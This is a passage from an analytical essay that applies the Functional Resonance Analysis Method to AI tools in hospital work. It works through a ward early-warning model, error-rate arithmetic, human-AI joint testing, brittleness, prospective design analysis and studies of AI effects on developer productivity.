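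Because no function in the ward model checks this precondition, the FMV software would put a red ring around it. This warning would often be justified. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a systematic review by Moazemi and colleagues of 21 studies of AI in intensive care. About three-quarters of the studies lacked external validation, meaning they did not test the model on patients from outside the setting that supplied its data.

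The trained model itself could be either a resource or a control, since Hollnagel lists software among resources and algorithms among controls. Treating the model version as a control is useful because updates then appear in the same place as threshold changes, and both affect which patients get an alert. For a language model, the written instructions the hospital gives it would also be a control.

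The time aspect records the deadline for the score, while the model's actual response time is part of its output variability. The coding-agent study shows why analysts should state the deadline. In its FRAM model, a monitoring function reviews the agent's activity and produces a risk score, which acts as a control on whether the company accepts the agent's code. Monitoring happens after the agent's session, so the score may arrive when the code is already in use. The study discusses this delay, but its table of aspects leaves out time limits to keep the FRAM model manageable. An entry such as "score due before acceptance" would have represented this timing problem in the model.

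### One function or several?

An analyst can represent the whole model as one function, or use separate functions for training it, setting its threshold, calculating scores, monitoring its performance and updating it. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* notes that there are several ways to draw the boundary around a healthcare AI system, and that most developers have drawn it very narrowly.

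Modelling the machine-learning component as a single function is enough to study one night on the ward, but not to trace where changes come from over a year. If the number of alerts doubles in March, the diagram shows only that the function's output varies, not whether the hospital has admitted different patients, lowered the threshold or installed a new version.

Combining AI with people in one function hides even more. The coding-agent study uses one function for integrating code, which covers automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer. According to the study, the AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code, but the diagram cannot show this because it has no separate function for the AI reviewer.

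With separate functions, the analyst can trace how the hospital would find and correct a problem. Monitoring would receive the alerts and the records of patient outcomes, and would produce a performance report. The report would start an update, which would produce a new model version. That version should prompt the committee to review the threshold, a coupling that is easy to forget. The analyst can also check that each job has an owner, which a diagram with a single function would obscure. Lawday, a quality leader quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*, says most organisations may not have a defined owner for monitoring their AI.

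Separate functions have drawbacks too. The model calculates a score in seconds, while updates may be months apart. An analyst who studies one night has to treat updating as a background function, and one who studies a year misses nights like the one on which three delays coincided. The coding-agent study kept its policy-setting function in the background for a single task and moved it to the foreground to study drift over months. Splitting the model from its threshold also encourages people to judge each alone, although only the two together determine which patients get an alert. And if a supplier trains the model, the hospital may know too little about the training to do more than guess how that function varies.

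### Four kinds of variability

A learned model's output can vary in at least four ways, which an analyst can translate into FRAM's terms of timing and precision.

| Kind | Ward example | Effect on timing | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case error | The model misjudges a patient with unusual readings | The alert never comes | The alert concerns a stable patient |
| Gradual drift | The ward slowly takes in different patients | Over months, more alerts come late or not at all | The share of correct alerts slowly changes |
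| Sudden change at an update | A new version gives higher scores, but the threshold stays the same | From one day to the next, alerts come earlier | False alerts jump |
| Random variation between runs | A language model scores the same nursing notes differently each time | An alert appears on one run and not on the next | The same patient gets a high and a low score |

How a model's errors are classified in FRAM depends on what the analyst names as the output. If the output is the alert, a missed patient is an error of timing, because the alert comes "not at all". A false alert has to count as imprecise, since FRAM has no timing category for an output that should not have come. If the output is the score, every patient gets one on time, and both errors are errors of precision. Naming the alert suits the ward better because the alert starts the nurse's assessment.

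Drift and updates differ in speed and reach. The coding-agent study uses the term "model swap discontinuity" for what happens after an update, when the agent's behaviour changes overnight but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old version. This mismatch can cause trouble even when the new version is better. An update also affects everyone at once. A new model version may reach every ward in a hospital on the same day, whereas a tired nurse's readings vary on one ward for one shift.

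### What the error rates mean for the nurse

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the ward and 20 of them get seriously worse. Sensitivity is the share of these 20 for whom the model produces an alert. Specificity is the share of the other 980 for whom it produces none. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the model produces alerts for 16 of the 20 patients and misses 4. It also produces 98 alerts for stable patients, so 16 of its 114 alerts, or 14%, are correct.

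The analyst should judge the precision of this output by the alerts alone, because precision depends on the receiving function and the nurse's assessment receives only the alerts. The model is right about 898 of the 1,000 patients, but 86% of its alerts are false.

An imprecise alert can still be useful. The chance that a patient is getting worse is 2% overall, 14% after an alert and less than 0.5% without one. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each false alert, the 98 false alerts per 1,000 patients take about eight hours. That time may be justified by 16 early warnings, provided the false alerts don't come when she is needed elsewhere and don't lead her to ignore the correct ones.

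If drift lowers the sensitivity to 60% while the specificity stays at 90%, the model produces 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 11% are correct. The nurses would hardly notice getting 110 alerts instead of 114, but the number of missed patients doubles from 4 to 8. To detect this, someone has to count the patients who got worse without an alert, so the monitoring function needs patient records as well as alerts. The hospital would need roughly a thousand patients' records before the change stood out, because an unchanged model would miss eight or more of 20 patients about 3% of the time by chance.

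Real models balance sensitivity and specificity very differently. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a review, describes a sepsis model by Giannini and colleagues with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 26%, and one by Yang and colleagues with a specificity of 64% and a sensitivity of 90%. At those rates, Giannini's model would give this ward about 25 alerts, of which 5 would be correct, and miss 15 of the 20 patients. Yang's would give about 371 alerts, of which 18 would be correct, and miss 2 patients. An analyst would record mostly absent alerts for Giannini's model and mostly imprecise ones for Yang's. These figures are only an illustration, because sepsis is only one reason why patients get worse and both models would probably perform differently on another population.

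The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the proportion of patients who get worse, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients get worse, the original model would produce 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% would be correct. The same software is therefore a more precise function on a ward where a larger proportion of patients get worse.

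Case-by-case errors and random variation can produce the same error rate but need different remedies. Suppose the hospital runs the model twice on each patient and alerts the nurse if either run gives a high score. If the model always makes the same mistake about the same patient, it still misses four patients. If its mistakes are independent from run to run, it misses fewer than one on average, but false alerts rise from 98 to about 186. The hospital can find out which applies by running the model twice on old records and comparing the scores.

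### Does it matter who performs the function?

Hill and Slater call FRAM functions "agent agnostic", meaning that analysts can describe them without saying who or what performs them. Slater (2025), in *What is a Function in FRAM*, adds that how a function produces its result doesn't matter. This seems to suit a learned model, whose rules people can seldom read.

Describing functions without regard to who or what performs them works well for naming them and drawing most of their couplings. The performer still makes some difference, because someone modelling a nurse who adds up a score on paper would not think to include a precondition about training data.

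Who or what performs a function matters much more once the analyst describes variability. Early versions of FMV let users label each function as technical, human or organisational. Slater argues that people can make up for poor inputs. If a patient's breathing rate is missing, for example, the nurse can count his breaths. Without it, the formula may give no score, and a learned model may fill in a typical value and produce a score that looks like any other. Analysts can leave the performer out of a function's name, but they should record it in the description, as Hollnagel suggests.

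Slater (2025), in *The FRAM Function as a Turing Machine*, goes further and compares a function with an automaton, an abstract machine with a set of inputs I, a set of outputs O and a set of internal states S. Two rules govern it:

λ: S × I → S

δ: S × I → O

The rule λ determines the next state from the current state and input, and δ determines the output. Slater matches FRAM's inputs and outputs with I and O, and says the other four aspects shape the states. A Turing machine also has an unlimited memory tape, which none of these five parts represents, so "automaton" is the more accurate comparison.

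For the ward's model, the state would be the model version and the threshold, so an update changes the state. Under drift, the state and the rules stay the same, but the inputs come from different patients. This distinction is useful because a hospital could respond to a bad update by restoring the old version, which would do nothing about a change in its patients. Random variation does not fit the notation, since δ gives exactly one output for each state and input. Slater's *The Turing Analogy in FRAM* (2025) handles this by attaching probabilities, as when low pressure has a 60% chance of changing the state of the next function.

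The comparison does not account for errors on individual cases. An automaton can follow δ correctly and still produce a false alert for a stable patient, because whether the alert is false depends on the patient's condition. Slater's warning against relying too heavily on the formalism is mainly about people. With a learned model, the formalism falls short even when the rules are fixed, because the analyst also has to know how often those rules give the wrong answer for the patients on this ward.

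## When does AI damp variability, and when does it amplify it?

An AI component damps variability when the function that receives its output varies less than it otherwise would, and amplifies it when that function varies more. A hospital can't predict which will happen from a model's error rates alone, because they don't show what a nurse will do with the score. The same software can do both on the same night, depending largely on what the nurse can find out without it and how much time she has.

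### Consistency and early warning

The software gives the same readings the same score at any hour, whereas a tired nurse adding up points on paper makes mistakes. This should help her assessment, because by Hollnagel's rule a precise output does not add to the next function's variability. But the software can also be consistently wrong, for example by always scoring pregnant patients too high. Nurses can learn to allow for a consistent error, as they do with a doctor who always sounds unconcerned on the phone, until a software update changes the error.

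An early warning damps variability by giving people time. If the alert had come six hours before the patient in bed nine got seriously ill, the three delays on the bad night would have done him little harm. CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospitals, uses changes in how nurses measure patients they are worried about. According to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, it predicts that a patient is getting worse up to 42 hours earlier than typical methods. The article also reports a 12% increase in the number of patients who left hospital alive. This is very unlikely to mean a 12% higher survival rate, which would require at least a tenth of the comparison patients to have died. It may reflect how quickly patients went home.

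Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients monitored by CONCERN were also about 25% more likely to go to intensive care. With the system, staff were less likely to notice problems late, but intensive care had more work. Peter Liu, a reviewer who was enthusiastic about the trial, therefore advises hospitals to expand their intensive care units first.

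### When a second check adds nothing

An AI component can also serve as a second check on a person, or a person on the component. Suppose a nurse and the software each miss 10% of the patients who are getting worse. The share they miss together is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose a hospital uses two checks that each miss 10% of cases. If the checks are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so together they miss 1%. If the second copies the first, together they still miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. Real checks usually fall in between, because a patient with unusual symptoms is hard for everyone. If the second check misses 40% of what the first missed, together they miss 4%, which is four times the rate for independent checks.

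A person's check and a machine's check can depend on each other even when neither sees the other's answer. The nurse and the software both use the readings in the computer, so one mistyped blood pressure can mislead both. Her impression that a patient looks grey or talks strangely comes from observing the patient directly. It is less precise than a score, but it can catch mistakes that come from the readings.

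CONCERN gets part of its information from that second route, which is a strength. But if nurses came to trust the score and stopped taking extra measurements of patients who worried them, the system would lose the signal it was built on.

### How the same software amplifies

A model used in many places can make the same mistake in all of them at once. Suppose 20 wards each have one patient with the same rare illness. If each ward's nurse has a 10% chance of missing it, independently of the others, the hospital will miss two patients on average and almost never all 20. If all the wards use one model and it misjudges this illness, it will miss all 20. The model may still have a lower error rate than the nurses over a whole year. False alerts can also cluster. A faulty update that raises scores on 20 wards sends all the resulting calls to a single response team, whose phone line was already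 slow.

Software can also produce output faster than people can check it. A nurse who needs five minutes per alert can check 12 an hour. At 15 an hour she falls three further behind every hour, and after two hours a new alert waits 30 minutes, her entire time limit. She can keep up only by cutting each check to four minutes. Reviewers of AI-written code face the same problem, since a program can take longer to check than to generate. A more capable machine does not necessarily need less attention. IJtsma and Hargis (2025), in *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies*, cite studies in which more advanced robots needed more skill in cooperating with people.

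AI advice can also replace the judgement meant to check it. A nurse who reads "low risk" before she looks at the patient may judge the patient to be low risk because of that label, in which case her assessment is no longer an independent check.

### An experiment with right and wrong predictions

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University measured this effect in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, played the part of staff monitoring patients remotely (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Each participant reviewed demographic data, vital signs and laboratory results for ten patients and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. Accurate ratings would be high for patients who had needed emergency care and low for the rest.

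The cases were real ones from intensive care, and participants saw them under four conditions:

- no help from AI
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations that marked the relevant data on the display
- both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The measure seems to be the gap between participants' ratings for emergency and non-emergency patients. If so, someone whose ratings without AI averaged 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients would, at 100% worse, rate both groups the same. At 120% worse, she would be slightly more worried about the non-emergency patients.

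There was reason to expect a better result, because nurses working alone found some of the algorithm's difficult cases easy. Instead, participants shown a misleading prediction on such a case followed it, and the study's follow-on analyses suggest that they could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. In terms of the formula above, the second check missed what the first had missed, including patients it would have caught alone.

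The annotations hardly helped. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, and on their own they had a similar but weaker effect. Rayo attributes this to the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelming everything else. Other studies also cast doubt on whether explanations protect people from bad advice. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) describe a "white-box paradox", in which explanations had no effect or a harmful one. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* covers an experiment on computer-aided detection by Kunar, Montana and Watson. According to the title of their paper, more transparency impaired decisions in visual search.

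An average would have hidden the losses. If a typical gain is 60%, a typical loss is 108%, and one prediction in ten is badly misleading while the rest are very good, the average improvement is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or about 43%. A hospital that looked only at this figure would buy the tool. On this simplified calculation, the average stays positive until more than about a third of the predictions are badly misleading, but a missed emergency might outweigh several small improvements long before that point.

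The experiment is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size on a working ward. Most participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would differ, although the analysis allowed for clinical experience. Participants rated their concern about historical cases and could not examine the patients. The researchers built the tools to resemble products in use. Ten cases also give people little chance to learn how a tool behaves, so nurses who had used one for a year might follow it less, or more. The experiment tested the effect of misleading predictions but did not measure how often they occur.

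### Testing people and software together

The experiment used Joint Activity Testing, which the Ohio State group began developing in 2020. To apply it to the ward, testers would collect past cases that range from easy to hard, including some that the software judges well, some moderately well and some that it gets badly wrong. Nurses would work through them with and without the software, and the testers would plot the nurses' performance against case difficulty. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls these plots Joint Performance Graphs. A tool is brittle if the curve for nurses using the software starts higher than the curve for nurses without it and then drops steeply, whatever its average.

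Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) lists two minimum requirements to meet before deploying AI in such settings. Evaluators must test people and AI together and cover the range of AI performance from strong to weak.

Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, also want to extrapolate from the tested cases to untested ones. This is the least secure part of the method, because extrapolation assumes that a curve continues roughly as it began, and a sudden collapse breaks that assumption. The graphs are more convincing as a way to find a collapse within the tested range, if the testers have included hard enough cases. A review, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), calls the group's work promising but "not yet definitive". The method's developers admit that the testing is slow and expensive and needs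 expertise.

FRAM analysts could still make good use of the results, because they need the very numbers that such a test produces. For the coupling between the risk score and the nurse's assessment, a test could replace the experts' estimate of the damping or amplifying factor in Patriarca and colleagues' formula. Suppose the hospital tests its nurses and gets these invented results:

| | Cases the software judges correctly | Cases it gets wrong | All cases |
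|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Nurse alone misjudges | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| Nurse with software misjudges | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| Factor for the coupling | 0.5 | 4 | 0.7 |

An analyst who entered 0.7 would record a coupling that damps variability and look no further. The separate factors show that the coupling halves the nurse's errors nine times in ten and quadruples them the tenth time. The factor should therefore depend on whether the score is right, much as it depended on the actual output in the overtaking study.

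The same test can record how long each assessment takes, which would supply the timing factor. The percentages from the 2025 experiment cannot go into such a table because they describe strength of concern, not the share of patients misjudged. The hospital would also have to test nurses while they look after several patients, because testing a nurse with one case and plenty of time would not show how nurses perform on a busy night. It would have to repeat the test for each new model version.

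### Brittleness and graceful extensibility

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) defines brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past its boundaries, and graceful extensibility as the ability to stretch at those boundaries instead. A nurse who moves from a surgical ward to a maternity ward knows that the work is unfamiliar and asks a midwife. A learned model moved to the same ward keeps producing scores in the same format, so the format doesn't show that the setting has changed.

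In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods says that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health workers had to learn that the aggressive response to low blood oxygen suggested by existing guidelines could be an over-response. Physicians quickly formed an informal network to work out better treatment. A model trained on earlier patients would have kept recommending the earlier treatment until someone retrained it.

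Woods's measurable concept is saturation, the point at which current demands use up a system's capacity to respond. The nurse who can check 12 alerts an hour and receives 10 is not saturated, but a small disturbance would saturate them. The ward's software could contribute to each of the three breakdowns Woods describes near this point. Alerts may multiply when nurses are busiest, so that staff run out of capacity to respond as problems cascade. Wards that send more patients to intensive care, each for good reasons, may fill beds that other wards need. A committee may keep an old threshold despite growing evidence that the patients have changed. Woods recommends anticipation for the first problem, coordination between groups for the second, and learning before a failure occurs for the third.

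*The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, a lecture abstract by Woods, adds that systems are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, but fail less often than they otherwise would because people make up for the shortfalls. A hospital therefore has reason to be careful when interpreting a good safety record. If the ward's software has done no harm for two years, part of the credit may belong to nurses who ignored its worst scores, and a manager who took the record as proof that fewer nurses are needed would be cutting the staff who helped produce it.

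The theory is less useful for forecasting. Analysts can count alerts per hour, but Woods himself says that the boundary is uncertain and keeps moving, so nobody can work out how much spare capacity an unforeseen event will require. His evidence comes mostly from case studies, in which researchers already knew who had coped and who had collapsed.

### Restoring the damping

Slack has to exist before anyone needs it, so Woods (2019) calls for "preparatory investments". For the ward, that means a second phone line for the response team, or a nurse whose shift is not completely full. Both look like waste on ordinary nights, and software makes them easier to cut. If the model saves each nurse an hour and the hospital cuts staffing to match, the nurses are as busy as before and now depend on the model to finish their work. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*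 (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) warns against this arrangement because it makes people responsible for automated actions that they have no time to control.

Earlier or fewer alerts can give nurses more time. Raising the threshold cuts the number of alerts but misses more patients, so the committee should choose it with the nurses' hourly limit in mind. Jalaeian and colleagues rank technology by how assertive it is, from displaying data, through highlighting and recommending, to interrupting people, stopping their work and taking over. They advise using the least assertive alert that works, since a wrong message does more damage when it is forceful. They also hold that people must be able to take full control from the automation, and cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts in two crashes that killed 346 people.

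To keep a nurse's judgement independent, the hospital could have her record her own concern before she sees the score. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested a workflow of this kind with X-rays, in which participants saw the AI's findings only after making a provisional decision. The evidence does not clearly favour this order. Cabitza and colleagues found that diagnoses were more accurate when people saw the AI's answer first, and more accurate than those of either people or AI alone. Seeing the answer first might help on average and still do harm when the answer is wrong, but only a test that separates right from wrong advice could show this. Recording the nurse's view first would also give the committee feedback on the model that it otherwise lacks, and a large gap between her rating and the score would be a reason to ask a colleague to look.

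Warning people that the model may be wrong is harder, because a model cannot reliably detect its own mismatch with the world. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore want displays to show the automation's interpretation next to the evidence and its context. For example, a hospital's heart-rate alarm may go off constantly for a marathon runner, and showing his normal resting pulse beside it would explain why. But participants in the 2025 experiment could see the vital signs and followed the red bar anyway, so a display can follow this advice and still fail. Jalaeian and colleagues based their fourteen guidelines on 120 articles and the comments of 21 practitioners, and say the guidelines still need empirical evaluation. Rayo thinks that even a tool that does well on them probably isn't ready for use until someone has tested it with people.

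Some safeguards can work separately from the model. A separate function could compare each new patient with the training data and mark the score as unreliable if, for example, the patient is pregnant and the data included no pregnant patients. This would supply the precondition missing from the ward's FRAM diagram. Training nurses could also help. Woods describes operators of large software services who accept small failures, even in busy periods, to learn how to handle bigger ones. The hospital could do this more safely by including wrong scores in practice cases, then checking which nurses notice them and what they were looking at when they did.

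## Can FRAM foresee how AI will change existing work?

Joint Activity Testing needs a working tool and people who can try it. A hospital that is still deciding what to buy may have neither, so its analysts have to reason from how staff work now. FRAM can help them find which of the staff's current adjustments a planned AI tool would disrupt. It is much harder to foresee how staff will adjust to the tool once it is in use, and the main studies that used FRAM to plan a change do not report checking their predictions later.

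### Work that does not exist yet

In 1999 Sidney Dekker and David Woods called this difficulty the "envisioned world" problem. Designers study current work to build a new tool, but the tool changes the tasks, the skills people need and the ways the work can go wrong. In 2000 Woods and Dekker gave four reasons why forecasts fail. People imagine the same change differently, and each forecast leaves out most of what the work would involve. Forecasts can also contradict what researchers know about similar changes. And people who favour a new system tend to be too sure that it will have the effects they predict and no others.

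Suppose the hospital wants to replace the ward's night rounds. Patients would wear sensors that measure pulse, breathing, blood pressure and temperature all night, and a machine-learning model would read the data and alert a nurse. The head nurse imagines staff having more time for patients, while the finance director imagines having fewer staff. Neither has thought about what a nurse does when a sensor comes loose during the night.

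Morey, Rayo and Woods argue in AI Frontiers that AI can make difficult work easy and easy work difficult. On this ward, collecting the numbers would become easy, but nurses would have to make time to notice that a patient is talking strangely, which they now do in the course of the round.

### From present work to the planned tool

*Design Analysis*, a page on the FRAM website, treats a planned system as work-as-imagined, however detailed the specification. It offers questions to ask about a design, and these fit into the usual FRAM steps.

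The analyst first models an ordinary night as it is now, using observation as well as interviews. She then lists the informal adjustments that keep the work going and what each one depends on. *Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015) provides questions that help identify these, such as who needs a function's output and whether unofficial practices govern the function.

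Next she puts the AI into the model. FRAM names functions without saying who performs them, and this can mislead her. A nurse who records vital signs produces two outputs, the readings and her concern about a patient, but the sensors produce only the readings. The name "To record vital signs" fits both, so the diagram seems to need no change. Once the analyst deletes the second output, the FMV software puts a red ring on the assessment's input "nurse's concern". The analyst gets this warning only because someone mentioned the concern in an interview.

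For each adjustment, she asks whether it would lose its input, its time or its purpose.

| What nurses do now | What it depends on | With the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a confused patient while measuring him | Being at the bedside | Loses its input, unless something else brings the nurse there |
| Write readings on paper when busy and type them in later | A gap between measuring and typing | Loses its purpose, because readings arrive at once |
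| Measure again when the readings are too old for the response team | Equipment and a few spare minutes | Seldom needed, but the ward may have given up the equipment when a sensor fails |
| Start the round with the most worrying patient | Freedom to choose the order | Loses its time, if alerts decide whom the nurse sees first |

The second row shows a clear gain. The sensors would have prevented the bad night, which depended on readings waiting on paper. They would also have done well on the good night, because the confused patient's readings were already abnormal. A patient who is confused while his readings are still normal would be worse off.

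The analyst then looks for new functions. Someone has to check loose sensors, correct wrong readings and explain to a worried patient why a nurse has woken him. Staff may also find ways around the system, such as pausing the sensors while a patient walks to the bathroom.

Each of these takes time, and the FRAM model cannot show how much. Suppose the ward has 30 patients and nurses now measure each one three times a night, taking five minutes each time. The sensors would save seven and a half hours of work. But an AI model that scores every patient every five minutes for eight hours produces 2,880 scores a night instead of 90. If one score in a hundred leads to a false alert, the nurses would get about 29 false alerts a night instead of one, and checking them at five minutes each would take 2.4 hours. The true number would probably be lower, because a patient's consecutive scores resemble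 each other. The ward would still save time, but nurses can postpone a round more easily than an alert. The analyst can identify the new checking function with FRAM, but she needs a trial on the ward to measure the false-alert rate.

Finally, she takes the revised model to the nurses and the response team and goes through particular nights with them, including one on which the sensors fail. If they say they want to see every patient at least once, she can draw a version with one round a night and compare it with the version that has none. *Design Analysis* recommends comparing alternatives like this to find out where a change removes capacity to adapt, and deciding in advance what to monitor once the change is introduced.

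FRAM's website is inconsistent about how much such an analysis can predict. *Prospective Analysis* claims that an instantiation can be used to predict how an event will develop, although it may not identify specific outcomes. *Design Analysis* says the result is "not a final prediction of system behaviour". The second position is easier to defend, because a model contains only the couplings that somebody thought of.

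### Guidelines, sepsis care and ship pilots

Researchers have used FRAM prospectively for guidelines and services. These raise the same difficulty as a new tool, because one group designs work that another group will have to do. Clay-Williams and colleagues, for example, analysed two draft intensive-care guidelines before hospitals introduced them.

In Denmark, an intensive care unit and a medical ward disagreed about when patients were well enough to move between them. Doctors and nurses from both departments spent an hour and a half with a researcher building a nine-function model of a guideline for these transfers. The guideline was mainly meant to make patients and relatives feel secure about the move, but none of its functions served that purpose. It also relied on a short-notice meeting of a doctor and a nurse from each department. The diagram showed how much of the later work depended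 on this meeting, including the discharge and the patient's care plan. The clinicians concluded that the meeting was unrealistic and looked for another solution.

The other draft was a traffic-light plan for intensive-care beds in an Australian hospital, with green for spare capacity and red for cancelling planned operations. A researcher modelled it from the text alone and got 22 functions. Many of them, especially under red, had outputs that no other function used. Under green, the plan had no step for telling the surgeons that beds were free. The revised model had 20 functions and filled the gaps. The clinicians again dropped a daily meeting that busy people from three groups would have had to attend.

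Finding these problems took little effort. The researchers held their meetings over a few weeks but thought the whole process could fit into less than a day. But many of the problems were gaps in the text, and an analyst can find an unused output without knowing how anyone works. The paper calls the Danish model a model of work-as-done, yet also says it shows how the clinicians imagined future transfers.

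The researchers claim in the abstract that the changes prevented confusion. Nobody observed that confusion, because the hospitals never used the drafts, and the paper does not report how well the new versions worked for staff. The researchers also say that the real work happened in the meetings and that FRAM was a tool for the discussion, so participants might have found the same problems in a good meeting without a diagram.

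McNab and colleagues came closer to forecasting the effect of a tool. One proposal in their study of sepsis care was for community nurses to use an early warning score when reporting a patient. The model showed that someone would have to supply the nurses with thermometers and oxygen monitors, which they did not carry, and that the staff who arrange doctors' visits would need rules for responding to the score.

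The study also described an existing electronic template for recording measurements that did not fit the work of doctors on out-of-hours visits. One doctor said she saw it only once she was back in the car, after she had made her decision. Doctors had used it for 5 of the 50 patients whose records the researchers checked. An analyst who had asked by when doctors needed the template's guidance, such as "before the decision to admit", would probably have foreseen this problem.

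The local group decided against making the score compulsory because they expected managers to audit compliance and leave clinicians less room to adapt. Instead, they asked hospital staff to request the measurements during the admission call. This is a forecast of how people would adjust, but the study ended before anyone could check it. The interviewer was a local doctor, so some colleagues may have been guarded, and the researchers called their material "work-as-disclosed".

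The 2025 study *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* looked for better ways to manage blood thinners around operations. Its diagrams showed staff doing extra checks because patient information was scattered through the electronic record. An AI tool that gathered the information in one place could make those checks unnecessary. Before a hospital drops them, an analyst should find out whether they also catch errors in the record itself, since the tool would copy those errors.

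In *Here be monsters*, de Vries (2016) studied maritime pilots, who advise a ship's captain on board, and the operators who assist ships from shore. New systems for sharing navigation data will change both jobs. From interviews, focus groups and observation on ships and in control centres, she found that good assistance depended on local knowledge, preparation and trust between the pilot, the operator and the crew. Designers can use her FRAM model to identify specific things to protect when they move work ashore. But she described present work and did not forecast how a particular system would change it.

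de Vries and Bligård (2019), in *Visualising safety*, then compared five models of the same work, built with methods from several traditions including resilience engineering. They concluded that a model's usefulness for assessing safety in advance depends on how people apply it, and not on the method behind it. This agrees with what Clay-Williams and colleagues said about their meetings. It also means that a successful prospective study would not by itself show that FRAM was responsible.

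Testing FRAM's predictions properly would not be difficult. Before the sensors arrive, the ward's analyst could write down that nurses will get to confused patients later than they do now and that false alerts will interrupt them more often. She could also ask an experienced nurse who has not seen the FRAM model to write her own list. Six months later, somebody else could observe the ward and record which predictions came true and which changes neither list contained.

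### Developers who thought they were faster

Informed people can be very wrong about a tool they already use, as a study of software development shows. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. For every 100 minutes a task took without AI, the developers expected it to take 76 minutes with AI, but it took 119. After the study, they still believed it had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 60.

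The last step of a prospective analysis relies on people like these developers. They knew the work well, had access to the tool and still got the direction of the effect wrong. They may be better at predicting what they would do with a tool than how long the work would take, but the trial did not test this. To find out where the time went, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. Labelled recordings are a more reliable source for a FRAM model than interviews, but they take far more work.

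A pilot with a standard task can also mislead. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The two results are compatible because finishing a set exercise differs from changing a large code base that one knows well, so a trial with a set exercise is not a reliable way to forecast AI's effect on that work.

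The 2025 result also soon became dated. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the models had improved so much since February that a slowdown had become much harder to believe. That August, METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both estimates are compatible with no effect.

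METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because AI had changed the work being measured. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, although METR's lower pay may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up materially.

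The hospital should therefore record the night rounds in detail before the sensors arrive. Once nurses have stopped doing rounds, nobody can observe a normal one, and nurses who resumed them for a study would be out of practice.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project hardly needs. A FRAM analyst might find that no other function uses the dashboard. METR doubts even the lower figures. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and judged both claims exaggerated.

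### Work that people don't mention

AI tools also create unplanned work that people may not admit to. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account, describes how getting a generative AI system to function in an organisation took a series of workarounds, including preparing material before the system could use it. One case is little evidence of how common this is, but "to prepare the input" is the kind of function that a buyer leaves out.

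*The Fabricated Front* (2026) collects workers' accounts of AI. A project lead at a software company said that AI meeting notes could fail to record assigned tasks. When notes are available, fewer people attend, so fewer people can correct them. An analyst could have foreseen this with a FRAM model if the model showed that attending a meeting also gives people the knowledge to check the notes. Another worker edits AI text into his own style and may even add a grammatical error so that colleagues will think he is human. That adjustment depends on what colleagues expect of each other, and it is hard to see how anyone would have predicted it from a model of the earlier work.

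Workers also have reasons to hide such habits. *Configuration Work* (2025) reports that much use of language models at work is unauthorised, and that many people conceal it or play it down when asked. The researchers therefore worked with participants as fellow investigators for six to eight months. In a field experiment on an online labour marketplace, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers competing for longer contracts relied less on AI when an evaluator could see them doing so, because they feared it would make them look unsure of their own judgement. Interviews can therefore understate workers' use of AI, and observing them can change it.

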